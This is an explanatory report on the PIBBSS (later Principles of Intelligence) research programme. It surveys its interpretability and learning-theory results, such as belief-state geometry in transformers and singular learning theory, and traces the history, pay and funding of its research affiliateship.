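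A small example shows what they were looking for. Suppose a machine has two hidden states, A and B, and prints a 0 or a 1 at each step. It stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and otherwise switches. It prints a 1 with probability 0.8 in A and 0.3 in B. An observer who knows all this sees only the digits and has to guess the state. She starts with even odds and sees a 1. The probability that the machine was in A and printed a 1 is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, and for B it is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, so her probability for A rises to 0.40/0.55, or about 0.73. The machine may then switch, so her probability that it will be in A at the next step is 0.73 × 0.9 + 0.27 × 0.1, or about 0.68. If she then sees another 1, she should raise it to 0.85, and if she sees a 0, she should lower it to 0.38.

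The general rule is η′ = ηT(x) / (ηT(x)**1**), where η is the list of current probabilities and T(x) is a table of the chances of printing symbol x while moving from each state to each other state. Multiplying by **1**, a column of ones, adds up the results, and dividing by that total makes the new probabilities sum to one. In the example, the two products are 0.375 and 0.175, which add up to 0.55, so the new probabilities are 0.68 and 0.32.

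A machine of this kind is called a hidden Markov model, and the observer's probabilities are her belief state. Every possible belief is a point on a line if there are two hidden states, or in a triangle if there are three. Each corner of the triangle represents certainty about one state. For some machines, the beliefs an observer can reach form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

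Shai and Riechers's team trained a small transformer on the output of such a machine, called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three symbols. They never showed it the states. Each layer of a transformer updates a list of numbers called the residual stream, which here held 64 numbers for each position in the sequence. For every input, the researchers calculated the correct belief, then used linear regression to find the weighted sums of the 64 numbers that came closest to it. Plotting these sums showed the fractal.

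Regression on 64 numbers can produce impressive pictures by accident, so they ran several checks. The fractal emerged gradually during training. It still appeared when they fitted the regression to 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs so that each input was paired with the wrong one, all the points collapsed to the middle of the triangle.

Another experiment used a machine that prints two random bits and then a third bit that depends on whether the first two differ. An observer can have 36 distinct beliefs about it, and many of them give the same forecast for the next bit. The network kept the differences between such beliefs even though it didn't need them for that forecast. The distances between its internal representations matched the distances between the correct beliefs very well (R², the share of variation explained, was 0.95) and the distances between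 next-bit forecasts poorly (0.31). The beliefs were spread over several layers, and the researchers could not find them in any single one.

This is good evidence for the founders' bet, because the theory predicted an odd shape that the researchers could easily have failed to find. The task also doesn't force a network to store beliefs in this simple form. At a hackathon that PIBBSS co-hosted in June 2024, Rick Goldstein built a transformer by hand that solved the random-bits task perfectly, but linear regression could not recover its beliefs.

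The networks were tiny, however. The machines had three to five hidden states and two or three symbols, whereas a language model's vocabulary has more than 50,000. Shai and colleagues also hadn't tested whether the networks used the beliefs to make their predictions.

### What became of the idea

Correct updating happens step by step because each belief depends on the one before, but a transformer processes all the positions in a sequence at once. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) worked out how a small transformer updates beliefs under this constraint. Its attention mechanism, which moves information between positions, starts from the long-run average belief and adds a separate correction for each earlier symbol. The corrections shrink exponentially with distance. Their sum also forms a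 fractal, but its shape is wrong until the next part of the network corrects it. The team derived the attention pattern from the theory and found a close match in the trained network.

Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, extended the result to sequences best described with the mathematics of quantum states, or with a more general mathematics. Although the networks ran on ordinary computers, the similarities between their internal representations followed the geometry the theory predicted.

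The most serious challenge came from *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (X, 2026). Abdullah X trained small transformers on machines with four hidden states and read out the beliefs with R² between 0.78 and 0.93, but he did about as well with an untrained transformer with random weights, and as well or better using only the last four symbols. The last few symbols presumably contain most of what an observer of these machines needs to know, and even a random network passes them along. Being able to read out a belief therefore does not show that the network learned to form one.

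This criticism applies only partly to the 2024 paper. The fractal emerged during training, so an untrained network evidently would not have done as well on Mess3. But the paper's controls did not include a simple record of recent symbols.

A better test is to change the belief and see whether the predictions change. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried this on six openly available language models of roughly two to nine billion parameters. They gave the language models strings of the letters F, Q and V, produced by 40 different hidden Markov models, 30 of them designed for the study. The language models had no special training for the task and had to infer each process from the 20,000 letters they were given. The researchers could read out the correct beliefs from the network's activity with R² between 0.83 and 0.99.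 When they replaced the belief with a different one, the language model's predictions moved towards those the new belief implied. Inserting a random belief had no such effect.

Balcells and colleagues chose processes that language models were known to predict well, so the result may not hold for others. They also could not rule out that the models represent something else from which beliefs happen to be readable. Even so, going from toy networks to working language models is a large step, which the 2024 paper had left open.

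Unlike strings of Fs and Qs, ordinary writing has no known hidden states, so there are no correct beliefs to compare a model's with. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, still searched for triangles and similar shapes in Google's Gemma-2-9B. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) breaks a network's internal activity into many features, few of which are active at once, and Levinson looked for groups of features that together might encode a belief. He found 13 candidates. In five of them, position within the shape predicted the model's next word better than the best single feature did, as one would expect of a real mixture of beliefs. None of three randomly assembled groups passed this test. One of the five seemed to track whether a text was in the first, second or third person. But when Levinson tried to steer the model's writing with these shapes, the random groups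 scored about as well as most of the real ones, and he called the evidence preliminary.

Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, avoided the problem by hiding a known variable in the text. As a language model wrote, he nudged its activity in one of eight directions arranged in a ring, moving to a neighbouring direction every twenty words or so. He then trained a small transformer on the text and read out its belief about the current direction with an R² of 0.49. A comparison model scored 0.41 after training on text in which the direction jumped at random. The gap is small, but it disappeared in passages before the first switch, where the order of the ring doesn't help predict the direction. This suggests that the transformer had learned something about how the hidden variable moves.

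There is now good evidence that language models track hidden states in artificial sequences, and weak evidence that they do so in ordinary prose. None of these studies used belief states to catch or correct an AI system with bad aims. The method may eventually help with that, probably by letting researchers read how a model represents its situation, for example whether it is being tested.

### Fernando Rosas and a world made of parts

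A newspaper article has a topic, a tone, a grammar and an intended reader. A joint belief about all of these would need a separate probability for every combination, and there are soon too many combinations for any network to store.

Fernando Rosas, a lecturer at the University of Sussex with more than 125 published articles, came to alignment research from the study of complex systems. PIBBSS took him on as an affiliate after he attended one of its retreats in March 2024. Before that, he said, he had seen only engineers trying to "brute-force bigger and faster models" and vague discussions of policy. Much of his field concerns emergence, the question of when a system can be described at a large scale without the small-scale details. For example, a meteorologist can follow a storm without tracking molecules. The equivalent question for an AI system is which parts of its model of the world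 can be understood separately.

Rosas co-wrote *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) with eight others. They ran five small random processes side by side and merged the five outputs into a single symbol, so nothing in the data showed there were five. A full joint belief about the processes would vary in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs would need only two each, or ten in all. In the trained transformer, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in activity, and the parts representing each process lay in nearly separate directions.

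The team then added noise that made the five parts depend on one another, so that representing each part separately loses some information. The networks still used about ten dimensions early in training and only later spread into more. Apparently they tend to represent the world in separate parts even when this makes them somewhat less accurate. This is encouraging for interpretability, since a researcher might be able to study one part at a time. So far, the tendency has been shown only in small networks on artificial data.

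It is hard to tell how much of this came from Rosas. Shai and colleagues cite related 2025 work by Rosas, Alexander Boyd and others on splitting a large model of a process into modules, so he was at least working on the same question from the mathematical side. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the approach to transformers that have to track interacting agents. Nadine Spychala, a part-time fellow in 2024, tried to apply formal measures of emergence directly to safety evaluations, but PIBBSS described the results only as preliminary.

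### The geometry of good solutions

Singular learning theory reached alignment research without the fellowship. PIBBSS credits this to Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who recruited the mathematician Daniel Murfet and later joined the PIBBSS board. Two fellows then worked on the theory's weak points.

A model with one parameter, w, might have its lowest loss (error on the data) at w = 0. If the loss rises as w², the values of w with loss below a small ε span a length proportional to ε^(1/2). If it rises as w⁴, the curve is flatter near the minimum and the length is proportional to ε^(1/4). For ε = 0.0001, these powers are 0.01 and 0.1, so the range of nearly perfect settings is ten times as wide for the flatter curve. The exponent is called the learning coefficient, written λ. It equals d/2 in an ordinary model with d parameters and is smaller in a singular model, where many settings give the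 same behaviour.

Watanabe's central result concerns the free energy, a score in which lower is better. Bayesian inference, the ideal way of learning from data, favours solutions with low free energy. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) gives the formula as

F = nL + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + smaller terms,

where n is the number of data points, L is the average loss of the best solution and m is a whole number that makes a minor correction. The first term rewards a good fit. The second penalises complexity, with λ as the measure of how complex a solution really is. With 10,000 data points and equally good fit, a solution with λ = 1/4 beats one with λ = 1/2 by ¼ × log 10,000, or about 2.3. Ignoring the smaller terms, that makes it ten times as probable.

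If this held for neural networks, researchers could predict something about which solutions training will find and how well they will carry over to new data. But researchers train large networks with stochastic gradient descent, because Bayesian inference would take far too much computation. Stochastic gradient descent repeatedly picks a small random batch of data and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error on that batch.

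Guillaume Corlouer, a fellow in 2023, tested whether gradient descent ends up where the theory says Bayesian inference would. *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD*, the 2024 account of his experiments, describes models with only one or two parameters, few enough to view the whole loss landscape. In one model, a steep valley lay next to a flatter one. With a high enough learning rate (the size of the steps), every run that began in the steep valley eventually jumped to the flatter one, as the theory would suggest. When both valleys were flat, but to different degrees, no run left the less flat one during the simulations.

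The two-parameter models gave more surprising results. In these models, a long line of good solutions led to one especially flat point, with no hill in between. If the ground sloped upward in the ordinary way on either side of the line, random batches kept knocking the parameters off it, and they zigzagged towards the flat point. If the ground on either side was very flat, the runs got stuck near the line, although Bayesian inference would have favoured the flat point. They got stuck because the randomness in gradient descent comes from differences between batches, and close to a flat solution these differences become too small to move the parameters along the line.

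The founders had hoped for this kind of check on an analogy, and the results were mixed. Models with one or two parameters can show that the two kinds of learning may differ, but not how often they do in a network with billions. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2026), in *Almost Bayesian*, are more optimistic about large networks. They treat late training like a fluid seeping through porous rock, and conclude that gradient descent settles into a modified version of the Bayesian answer, limited by which regions it can reach. They found support for this picture in several models and datasets. Corlouer's stuck runs fit fairly well with their idea that some regions are hard to reach. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) studies the same problem in an idealised form of gradient descent with added noise. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists the problem as a central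 open question for mathematicians.

Yevgeny Liokumovich, a mathematician who was a fellow in 2024, worked on the "smaller terms" at the end of the formula. These terms would be negligible with unlimited data, but they can matter with finite data because log n grows slowly. It doubles from 6.9 to 13.8 between a thousand and a million data points, so an advantage of ¼ in λ amounts to 1.7 at a thousand and 3.5 at a million. A constant of 3 would be enough to reverse the ranking at a thousand data points.

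Part of that constant comes from the prior, the weight given to each setting before any data arrive. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) works through a common choice, a bell curve around zero, which penalises a solution by the square of its distance from zero. That distance depends on how one writes the model's parameters. Statisticians often avoid this problem with the Jeffreys prior, which stays the same however one writes them. In a singular model, however, the usual formula gives no weight to the singular points, which are the ones of most interest. According to PIBBSS, Liokumovich derived the constant terms and extended the Jeffreys prior to singular models. This was a useful repair to a tool that other people were already using, and it required a trained mathematician.

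### Ants, norms and lawsuits

Matthew Lutz had studied army ants, which hunt in enormous raids that no single ant could plan. For his 2023 project, he asked whether groups of language models might also acquire abilities that their members lack, and whether these would differ from the abilities of one more powerful model. This matters for safety because a company might test a model alone and then release it to work in teams of thousands. Nora and Dusan describe a range of experiments but give no findings.

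Ant biology supplied the question and a warning that group abilities sometimes come as a surprise, but probably not much of the method. Ants in a colony are close relatives that evolution has shaped over millions of years to work together. Copies of a language model have even more in common than ants do, but their makers trained them mostly to answer people. Researchers still have to run the models to see which group abilities appear.

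Sambita Modak, in the same cohort, borrowed more of the method. She repeatedly prompted early versions of GPT-3 with their own output and studied how features of the text changed, much as a biologist might follow a trait through generations. She also wrote a review comparing evolution in living things and in AI systems. Aron Vallinder's 2024 study of cooperation among language models also drew on evolutionary ideas, in this case theories of cultural evolution. AAMAS, a conference on multi-agent systems, accepted it as a short paper.

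Ninell Oldenburg's project, also from 2023, came closer to a finished result. She built simulated agents that assume their neighbours share a set of rules and infer those rules by watching who obeys or breaks them. She tested whether agents with different initial beliefs would settle on the same rules, including rules about property. Oldenburg and Tan Zhi Xuan published the work at AAMAS in 2024. The assumption that people expect shared norms comes from the study of human societies, though an alignment researcher could have thought of the project.

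In at least one project, ideas seem to have moved from AI to cognitive science instead. The study from the 2022 fellowship that appeared at the cognitive science conference in 2024 is about whether reinforcement learning can model how people learn across their development. It may be good cognitive science, but it is less directly useful for alignment.

The best-known result from outside the natural sciences is Gabriel Weil's paper on tort law, which Vox reported on. Weil proposed holding AI developers strictly liable, so that they would pay for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. He also proposed punitive damages to cover risks too large to insure. The paper clearly belongs with the transferred ideas, because its argument is entirely legal.

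### A cancer biologist and the neuroscientists

Matthew Clarke is the clearest example of a scientist who brought little of his old subject into alignment research. For his doctorate at Cambridge, he used computer models of networks to look for better combinations of breast cancer drugs, and he then worked at University College London on predicting how tumours become resistant. As a fellow in 2024, he studied sparse autoencoders, a standard interpretability tool, in GPT-2 Small, a standard model for such experiments.

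Researchers like SAE features because they hope to interpret them one at a time. If one feature means "legal language" and another means "French", a passage of French law should activate both, and knowing the meaning of each should be enough. This works best when the features are independent. Clarke found in *SAE Latent Co-occurrence* that some features occur together in clusters. One cluster seemed to map the position of a piece of text within a web address. In other cases, several features together helped resolve an ambiguous word.

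PIBBSS described this as a challenge to basic assumptions about SAEs, but Clarke's summary is more cautious. Most of the features could still be understood individually, and the clusters became smaller and rarer as he moved to SAEs with more features. He concluded that the clusters may be mainly a product of small SAEs that divide things up too coarsely.

A later paper, *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), studies the whole set of active features and reports that changes in the set do not follow changes in meaning as people judge it. Adding up separately labelled features may therefore not be enough to understand ordinary text. The belief-state research suggests one possible reason. If a network stores a belief as a point in a triangle, no single direction captures it, and an SAE will have to cover the triangle with several features that tend to appear together, a possibility that Levinson's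 search depends on.

None of this needed cancer biology, and a computer scientist could have chosen the same project and used the same tools. Clarke's experience with complicated networks and messy data must still have helped, and PIBBSS praised his rigour. Alignment research presumably gains from a careful scientist wherever the methods come from.

Nischal Mainali's 2023 project applied methods from neuroscience to language models. Neuroscientists who record from many cells at once often treat the activity as a single point in a space with one dimension per cell. As the animal moves or makes a decision, the point traces a shape, which may show what the cells are doing together even when no single cell does. Mainali's mentor, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, told PIBBSS that he strongly believed the findings were important for interpretability researchers. Jan Bauer took a related approach in 2024,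 when he studied the geometry of how language models learn from examples in a prompt.

A fellow in Mainali's cohort found that neuroscience methods do not transfer directly. Many of these methods exist because neuroscientists can record only a few cells, noisily, and have few chances to intervene. Researchers can record everything in a language model and change any number in it, so they have little use for techniques that guess at unrecorded cells. The idea of looking at shapes does carry over, but interpretability researchers were also finding shapes, such as the days of the week arranged in a circle, without much help from neuroscience.

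Shai was also a neuroscientist, and his results have had far more follow-up. A likely reason is that computational mechanics let him predict the shape in advance, whereas population geometry mainly describes whatever shape is found. The theory came from physics, but his neuroscience training probably helped with the experiment, since neuroscientists routinely use linear regression to read a variable out of many units.

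### How much of it was alignment theory?

In a rough sorting, about half of the thirty projects from 2023 and 2024 were alignment theory, including work on agency, decision-making, causality and the mathematics of learning. At most four were interpretability in the strict sense. Another five were experiments on how language models behave, alone or in groups, and the rest covered law, governance, ethics and a few other subjects. Some projects could fit more than one category. For example, Corlouer and Liokumovich both did theory that they hoped would be useful for interpretability. *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (Hoogland, 2025) applies the same theory to interpretability and directly to alignment.

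The balance changes if one counts only work that other researchers have taken up, because the belief-state work has by far the longest series of follow-up studies, and all of them examine the insides of networks. The work starts from a general theory of what any good predictor must represent, but researchers judge it by interpretability experiments. PIBBSS also placed its own research between theory and experiment. In its Manifund request, it agreed with the pure theorists that safety needs new concepts, but thought they made too little use of experiments on existing models.

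Some of the purely theoretical work was solid as theory. Martín Soto looked for a procedure that would let an agent commit to good policies before working out certain logical facts, and found one that had many of the properties he wanted but lacked some important ones. His mentor, Abram Demski, estimated a 20% chance that Soto would eventually surpass everyone else in alignment. Magdalena Wache produced a full paper on how to describe cause and effect when the same system can be viewed at several levels of detail. These projects have more to do with mathematics and philosophy than with brains, ants or physics, and they are hard to test on present-day systems.

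PIBBSS also complained that researchers in mechanistic interpretability did too little to rule out dull explanations for their findings. X used an untrained network to run such a check on the line of research that PIBBSS was proudest of. The idea survived, but the check weakened the case for it. Intervention experiments in 2026 have since restored part of that case.

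## What kind of job was the research affiliateship?

The affiliateship was the closest thing to a research job that PIBBSS offered when the first affiliates started, around January 2024. Adam Shai did part of the belief-state research as an affiliate, which shows that the arrangement could produce good work, though it is less clear that anyone could have planned a career around it.

### The offer in 2023

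PIBBSS offered affiliates $5,000 a month, or $30,000 for the initial six months, with a review to decide whether to extend the post to twelve. Fellows had been getting $3,000 a month. Each affiliate had a contact at PIBBSS with whom they could discuss their research. Affiliates had to report on their progress and attend a retreat every quarter, but PIBBSS asked little else of them.

Affiliates could live anywhere, and PIBBSS was willing to help them move somewhere with more alignment researchers. But when a reader from the San Francisco Bay Area who had no valid passport asked whether they could attend only the events near home, PIBBSS replied that affiliates had to come to the retreats, about half of which would be in Europe.

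PIBBSS wanted people who could direct their own research. Most applicants who passed the first stage could expect at least one interview, and some might also get a work task of two to five hours. PIBBSS planned to accept new affiliates about once a quarter and to hire two to six over the first six months.

The advertisement seemed to guarantee only the six months and was ambiguous about what would follow. PIBBSS offered the prospect of a "serious long-term home", "including the possibility of permanent positions". But it also described the programme as an experiment that it might expand or shrink, and it had not decided whether affiliates should stay for fixed or open-ended periods.

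PIBBSS was short of money for the affiliateship from the start. Late in 2023, while it was still choosing the first affiliates, it told potential donors that it would have been excited to make at least two more offers. It had the staff to support more people but needed about $35,000 more for each one. New donations would go either to more affiliates or to keeping the existing ones beyond six months.

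PIBBSS also did not count affiliates as staff at first. In a spring 2024 hiring post, it said it had three full-time staff and was supporting five affiliates. It was recruiting separately for its core team, whose members would help decide what the organisation did. At that stage an affiliateship was perhaps closer to a research grant that came with colleagues than to ordinary employment. The distinction was less clear by January 2025, when PIBBSS told donors it might spend money on "more affiliates or other technical staff".

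### What "Reverse-MATS" meant

PIBBSS later said it launched the affiliateship "to support sustained research efforts". A three-month fellowship is long enough for one project, but a research agenda takes much longer because it is a series of projects in which each result affects the next. The belief-state research, for example, took about two years to get from tiny networks to working language models.

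The affiliateship was also meant to bring established academics with relevant but neglected expertise into AI safety, an aim PIBBSS called "Reverse-MATS" in the spring 2024 post. MATS selects scholars to suit established mentors rather than mainly for their own research ideas, according to Ryan Kidd of MATS. In Reverse-MATS, the newcomer to alignment is a senior scientist who brings the ideas.

Such a person doesn't need to learn how to choose a problem or run a research project, but may well need help with engineering. A theoretical physicist can have a good idea about how neural networks represent information without ever having trained one. Giving them a colleague who can build the experiment is quicker than sending them to a lecture course.

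PIBBSS cited Shai as its example, telling donors on Manifund that it had significantly improved the quality and speed of his experiments. PIBBSS was praising its own help, but Shai also said working there was probably his best research experience so far. Lucas Teixeira, who managed research for the affiliates and co-authored the belief-state paper, had previously been a research engineer at Conjecture, an AI safety company.

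PIBBSS hoped that affiliates would eventually lead their own research, which would also ease the shortage of mentors. Shai was due to supervise scholars in the next MATS programme. His main collaborator, Paul Riechers, had been a MATS scholar during part of the belief-state project, so ordinary MATS also contributed to the best example of Reverse-MATS.

The phrase describes only some of the affiliates, because PIBBSS also accepted independent alignment researchers with established track records who were already in the field. It also aimed to develop new research agendas, and for that an affiliate's previous career mattered less than the quality of the idea.

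In his comments on the Manifund request, Kidd saw little demand on the AI safety job market for "connectors", the kind of researcher he thought PIBBSS was well suited to developing. Successful connectors, he wrote, usually build an organisation, a team or a source of grants around themselves. If he was right, an affiliate whose funding ran out could not count on finding a similar job elsewhere, so the extension would have mattered a great deal to an academic who had given up a university post.

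### Who the affiliates were and how long they stayed

Shai was an affiliate by April 2024, when he and his colleagues posted their first account of the belief-state work, and he probably started with the first group in January. The paper they released in May lists him under both PIBBSS and Simplex, a new research organisation. PIBBSS still described him as an affiliate in its Manifund request, most of which seems to date from that summer. By September, Filan (2024), in *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics*, was introducing the two men as the co-founders of Simplex. Shai therefore seems to have spent a few months building Simplex while still an affiliate.

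Fernando Rosas was an affiliate by summer 2024. He was also a lecturer at Sussex and held research fellowships at Imperial College London and Oxford. He evidently did not have to leave academia, which must have made the short contract much less risky for him.

After a 2023 fellowship, Guillaume Corlouer wrote *An information theoretic study of lying in LLMs* (2024) with Dombrowski as part of the affiliateship. PIBBSS told donors that the two had begun and completed the study during the first cohort. Dombrowski may also have been an affiliate.

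A second group of affiliates joined from about the beginning of 2025. PrincInt's *Introducing PIRAMID*, from July 2026, says the organisation had hired a cohort of affiliates over the previous year and a half, and that several of them were now leading its new internal research division. The division's three team leaders are Dmitry Vaintrob, Andrew Mack and Ari Brill. Brill, a former astrophysicist, was certainly an affiliate, because Brill's forum profile gave the title "Research Affiliate" in March 2026 and "Researcher" by July. Vaintrob and Mack probably were too.

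| Researcher | Field of origin | First record at the organisation | Latest record there | Other or next post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam Shai | Neuroscience | April 2024, but probably started in January | Summer 2024 | Co-founder of Simplex |
| Guillaume Corlouer | Unclear | Summer 2023, as a fellow; affiliate in early 2024 | First half of 2024 | Unclear |
| Fernando Rosas | Complex systems | Retreat in March 2024; affiliate by that summer | Summer 2024 | Held university posts at the same time |
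| Dmitry Vaintrob (probably an affiliate) | Mathematics | Summer 2024, in another role | July 2026 | Team leader in the same organisation |
| Andrew Mack (probably an affiliate) | Unclear | April 2026 | July 2026 | Team leader in the same organisation |
| Ari Brill | Astrophysics | March 2026 | July 2026 | Team leader in the same organisation |

Vaintrob is the only one of the six whose paid work for the organisation is known to span more than a year. His first and latest known roles are about two years apart, though he may have left and come back in between. Shai probably did at least six months of paid work. The known dates do not establish six months for any of the other four, whether as affiliates or in later posts, but they give only the minimum time each person worked. Brill and Mack, for example, could have started at any time from early 2025.

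PIBBSS's own totals give a rough upper limit on how many of the first group stayed for more than twelve months. It counted five affiliates in spring 2024 and six in the Manifund request. When it advertised the 2025 fellowship that winter, it said it was hosting three "technical researchers in 6-month programs". An affiliate who started in January 2024 would have completed a year at about that time. Even if all three researchers came from the earlier six, at most three of the six are likely to have stayed for more than twelve months. Some or all of the three may have been new, so the number may well be zero.

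This calculation assumes that PIBBSS counted the same kind of people each time. Its count of three may have left out part-time affiliates, such as academics with other jobs. PIBBSS updated the Manifund request in January 2025 but left the figure of six unchanged, and it was probably out of date by then.

Two or three of the original six are missing from the table, and so is anyone from the second group who did not go on to lead a team. People who stay and get promoted are easier to trace than people who leave quietly after six months, so the table probably makes the affiliateship look more durable than it was.

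### The scouts of summer 2024

At first, PIBBSS left the choice of topic largely to the affiliate. By spring 2024 it was shifting resources from bringing people into the field in general to research directions it had picked itself. It expected this shift to continue and perhaps speed up.

That summer it hired Vaintrob, Lauren Greenspan and Eric Winsor to set technical priorities for the affiliateship and start looking for candidates. Vaintrob had a doctorate from MIT and had been a visiting assistant professor of mathematics at Berkeley. Greenspan had a doctorate in high-energy physics from the University of Porto and had been a postdoc at New York University. Winsor had studied mathematics and computer science and, like Teixeira, had been a research engineer at Conjecture.

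All three already did alignment research, so they were well placed to judge whether an academic's idea was relevant to it. But none came from biology, neuroscience or the social sciences. If people tend to notice promising work in fields they know, this group was more likely to find a physicist than an ecologist.

PIBBSS hired them only for the summer. Vaintrob went on to lead the new division's work on learning theory, but less is recorded about Greenspan and Winsor. The search for a direction led to an agenda that applies the methods of statistical physics to neural networks. Statistical physics explains how a system with a huge number of randomly moving parts can still behave predictably as a whole. PrincInt's *Statistical physics for ambitious interpretability* describes a workshop in April 2026 at which Vaintrob, Mack and Brill presented parts of the agenda, which the organisation had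 been building for about a year.

Such workshops may also have taken over some of the scouting. Many April attendees said afterwards that they were interested in collaborating or moving to related topics. A workshop lets the organisation see how academics think about a problem before paying any of them a salary.

By then the affiliateship had become a different kind of job. In 2023, PIBBSS had offered to help affiliates develop their "personal research agendas", but it hired the second group to "test candidate directions" for the organisation. An affiliate hired to test a direction has less freedom, but the organisation has a good reason to keep them if the direction turns out well. For Brill, and probably for Vaintrob and Mack, the affiliateship worked as a long trial period for a research post.

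Kidd wrote in 2024 that he worried PIBBSS might be moving away from speculative research towards mainstream interpretability. He thought this would be a mistake because the field needed a home for "weird ideas". His fear came only partly true, since using statistical physics to study neural networks is still fairly unusual in alignment research. But a biologist or legal theorist with their own research agenda would probably have found it easier to get an affiliateship in 2023 than in 2025.

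### Higher pay but no vacancies

Pay had risen by 2026. According to a March 2026 copy of PrincInt's *Affiliate Program* on another website, full-time affiliates received $6,000 to $10,000 a month, and exceptional candidates could get more. Over a full year, that range is $72,000 to $120,000, compared with $60,000 under the first terms.

The initial contract was still normally six months, with a review for an extension, though in exceptional cases the organisation would offer twelve months from the start. Affiliates could work part-time and choose where they lived. They could also get money for conferences and computing, and office space if they needed it.

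Principles of Intelligence still hoped to provide "a long-term home", now "including permanent positions", without the word "possibility". But it announced on the same page that it was "not actively enrolling new affiliates". Interested researchers could send a general application for it to consider when the programme expanded. On a February 2026 copy of its home page, it still advertised the affiliateship to "established researchers" without mentioning that it was closed.

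There had been earlier signs that the programme would not grow quickly. In January 2025, PIBBSS said it would use unrestricted donations to add fellows before affiliates. This is understandable, since it estimated that by then an affiliate cost $50,000 for six months and a fellow cost $30,000. At about the same time, it was seeking funding for research posts longer than six months.

Gavin Leech, who had volunteered on PIBBSS's admissions team, commented on Manifund that as far as he knew the organisation usually had less than a year's money in hand. An employer with so little funding can hope to keep a researcher for a second year but can hardly promise it. When Principles of Intelligence announced its research division in July 2026, it said it would be hiring but did not say it would reopen the affiliateship.

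## Has the organisation offered longer-term research jobs since?

By 2026 Principles of Intelligence was advertising full-time research posts with no stated end date, though how long they last will depend largely on funding. It had also put three of its own researchers in charge of teams.

### Most of the money was for fellowships

The Long-Term Future Fund, the fellowship's first funder, granted it $305,000 at the end of 2021 through a group called EA Switzerland. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues explained the decision in the fund's report on that round, *December 2021*. Their main reason was the strong group of mentors, but they worried that researchers from other fields "might not stick around" in AI safety afterwards, and they saw the grant partly as a way to find out. At the time, PIBBSS had no research jobs of its own for fellows to move into.

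Open Philanthropy gave its 2023 grant for "a summer research fellowship for academics", and Good Ventures lists the same purpose for its much larger 2025 grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), which recommends grants for the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and other donors to make, chose general support, which PIBBSS could spend on researchers' salaries. Two years later the fund recommended over a million dollars, but its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists nearly all of it as a pledge to match other people's donations.

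| Date | Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | Long-Term Future Fund | $305,000 | First summer fellowship |
| March 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $239,000 | Summer fellowship |
| Second half of 2023 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $186,000 | General support |
| April 2025 | Open Philanthropy | $1,686,290 | Summer fellowship |
| 2025 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $20,000, plus up to $994,000 in matching funds | General support |
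| By July 2026 | UK AI Security Institute, Long-Term Future Fund and Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy's new name) | Not stated | Interpretability division |

Excluding the matching pledge and the grants of unknown size, the total is about $2.4 million, 92% of it for fellowships. The table leaves out smaller donations, such as the $25,000 that Ryan Kidd of MATS gave through Manifund in 2024, and probably some larger ones.

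There is no recorded grant to PIBBSS between late 2023 and April 2025, the period in which it had to decide whether to extend the first affiliates' contracts. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) does not list PIBBSS, although the fund published most of its recommendations but not all. The $186,000 grant from 2023 would have paid for the five affiliates PIBBSS had in spring 2024 for six months, at its quoted rate of $35,000 each, with about $11,000 left over. PIBBSS may not have spent the grant this way, but the calculation gives an idea of how little money there was for a second six months.

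Researchers could also get money directly from the same donors. Lightspeed Grants, which Tallinn also funded, recommended $75,500 in 2023 for "Shai Interpretability Research", presumably Adam Shai's. In 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $74,000 for Simplex, the organisation Shai co-founded. A successful affiliate therefore needed a long contract with PIBBSS less, and PIBBSS had to compete for funds with people it had supported.

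The 2025 matching pledge was the first large sum on the list that could pay for lasting research jobs. Tallinn would match every dollar the organisation raised elsewhere by 30 June 2026, up to $994,000. It is unclear how much of this the organisation claimed.

The pledge also depended on a few enthusiastic evaluators. The fund divided its evaluators into three tracks. The three on one track recommended $1,002,000 of the total, while the six on the main track recommended $12,000. This is partly by design, since the fund prefers to support things that at least one evaluator is excited about. But an employer that depends on this process might get much less from the next panel.

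### One researcher for a year or three fellows for a summer

PIBBSS prices an affiliate at $50,000 for six months and a fellow at $30,000 for three months. At the affiliate rate, keeping one researcher for a year would cost $100,000, about as much as 3.3 fellows.

A month of a fellow's time cost $10,000, against about $8,300 for an affiliate's, so $100,000 would buy ten months of fellows' work or twelve months of an affiliate's. Fellows also spend much of their time learning the field. But funding fellows gives three more scientists a chance to try alignment research, and one of them may turn out to be exceptionally good at it.

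When PIBBSS had money to spare, it put fellows first, which makes sense for an organisation that mainly wants to bring people into a field. This also meant that a researcher hoping for a second year was competing with the next summer's cohort for funding.

PIBBSS described three possible budgets in its Manifund request:

- The smallest, $1.2 million, would pay for 12 months of operations, four technical staff and ten fellows.
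- The main one, $3 million, would pay for 18 months of operations, an average of seven technical staff and twenty fellows.
- The largest, $5.1 million, would pay for 24 months of operations, eight technical staff and two cohorts of twenty.

PIBBSS planned to keep some researchers for a year even with its smallest budget. An extra $2.1 million on top of the main budget would have added only one technical post, with most of the money going towards running for longer and a second cohort. None of the budgets covered more than two years, so PIBBSS could not have guaranteed anyone's salary beyond that.

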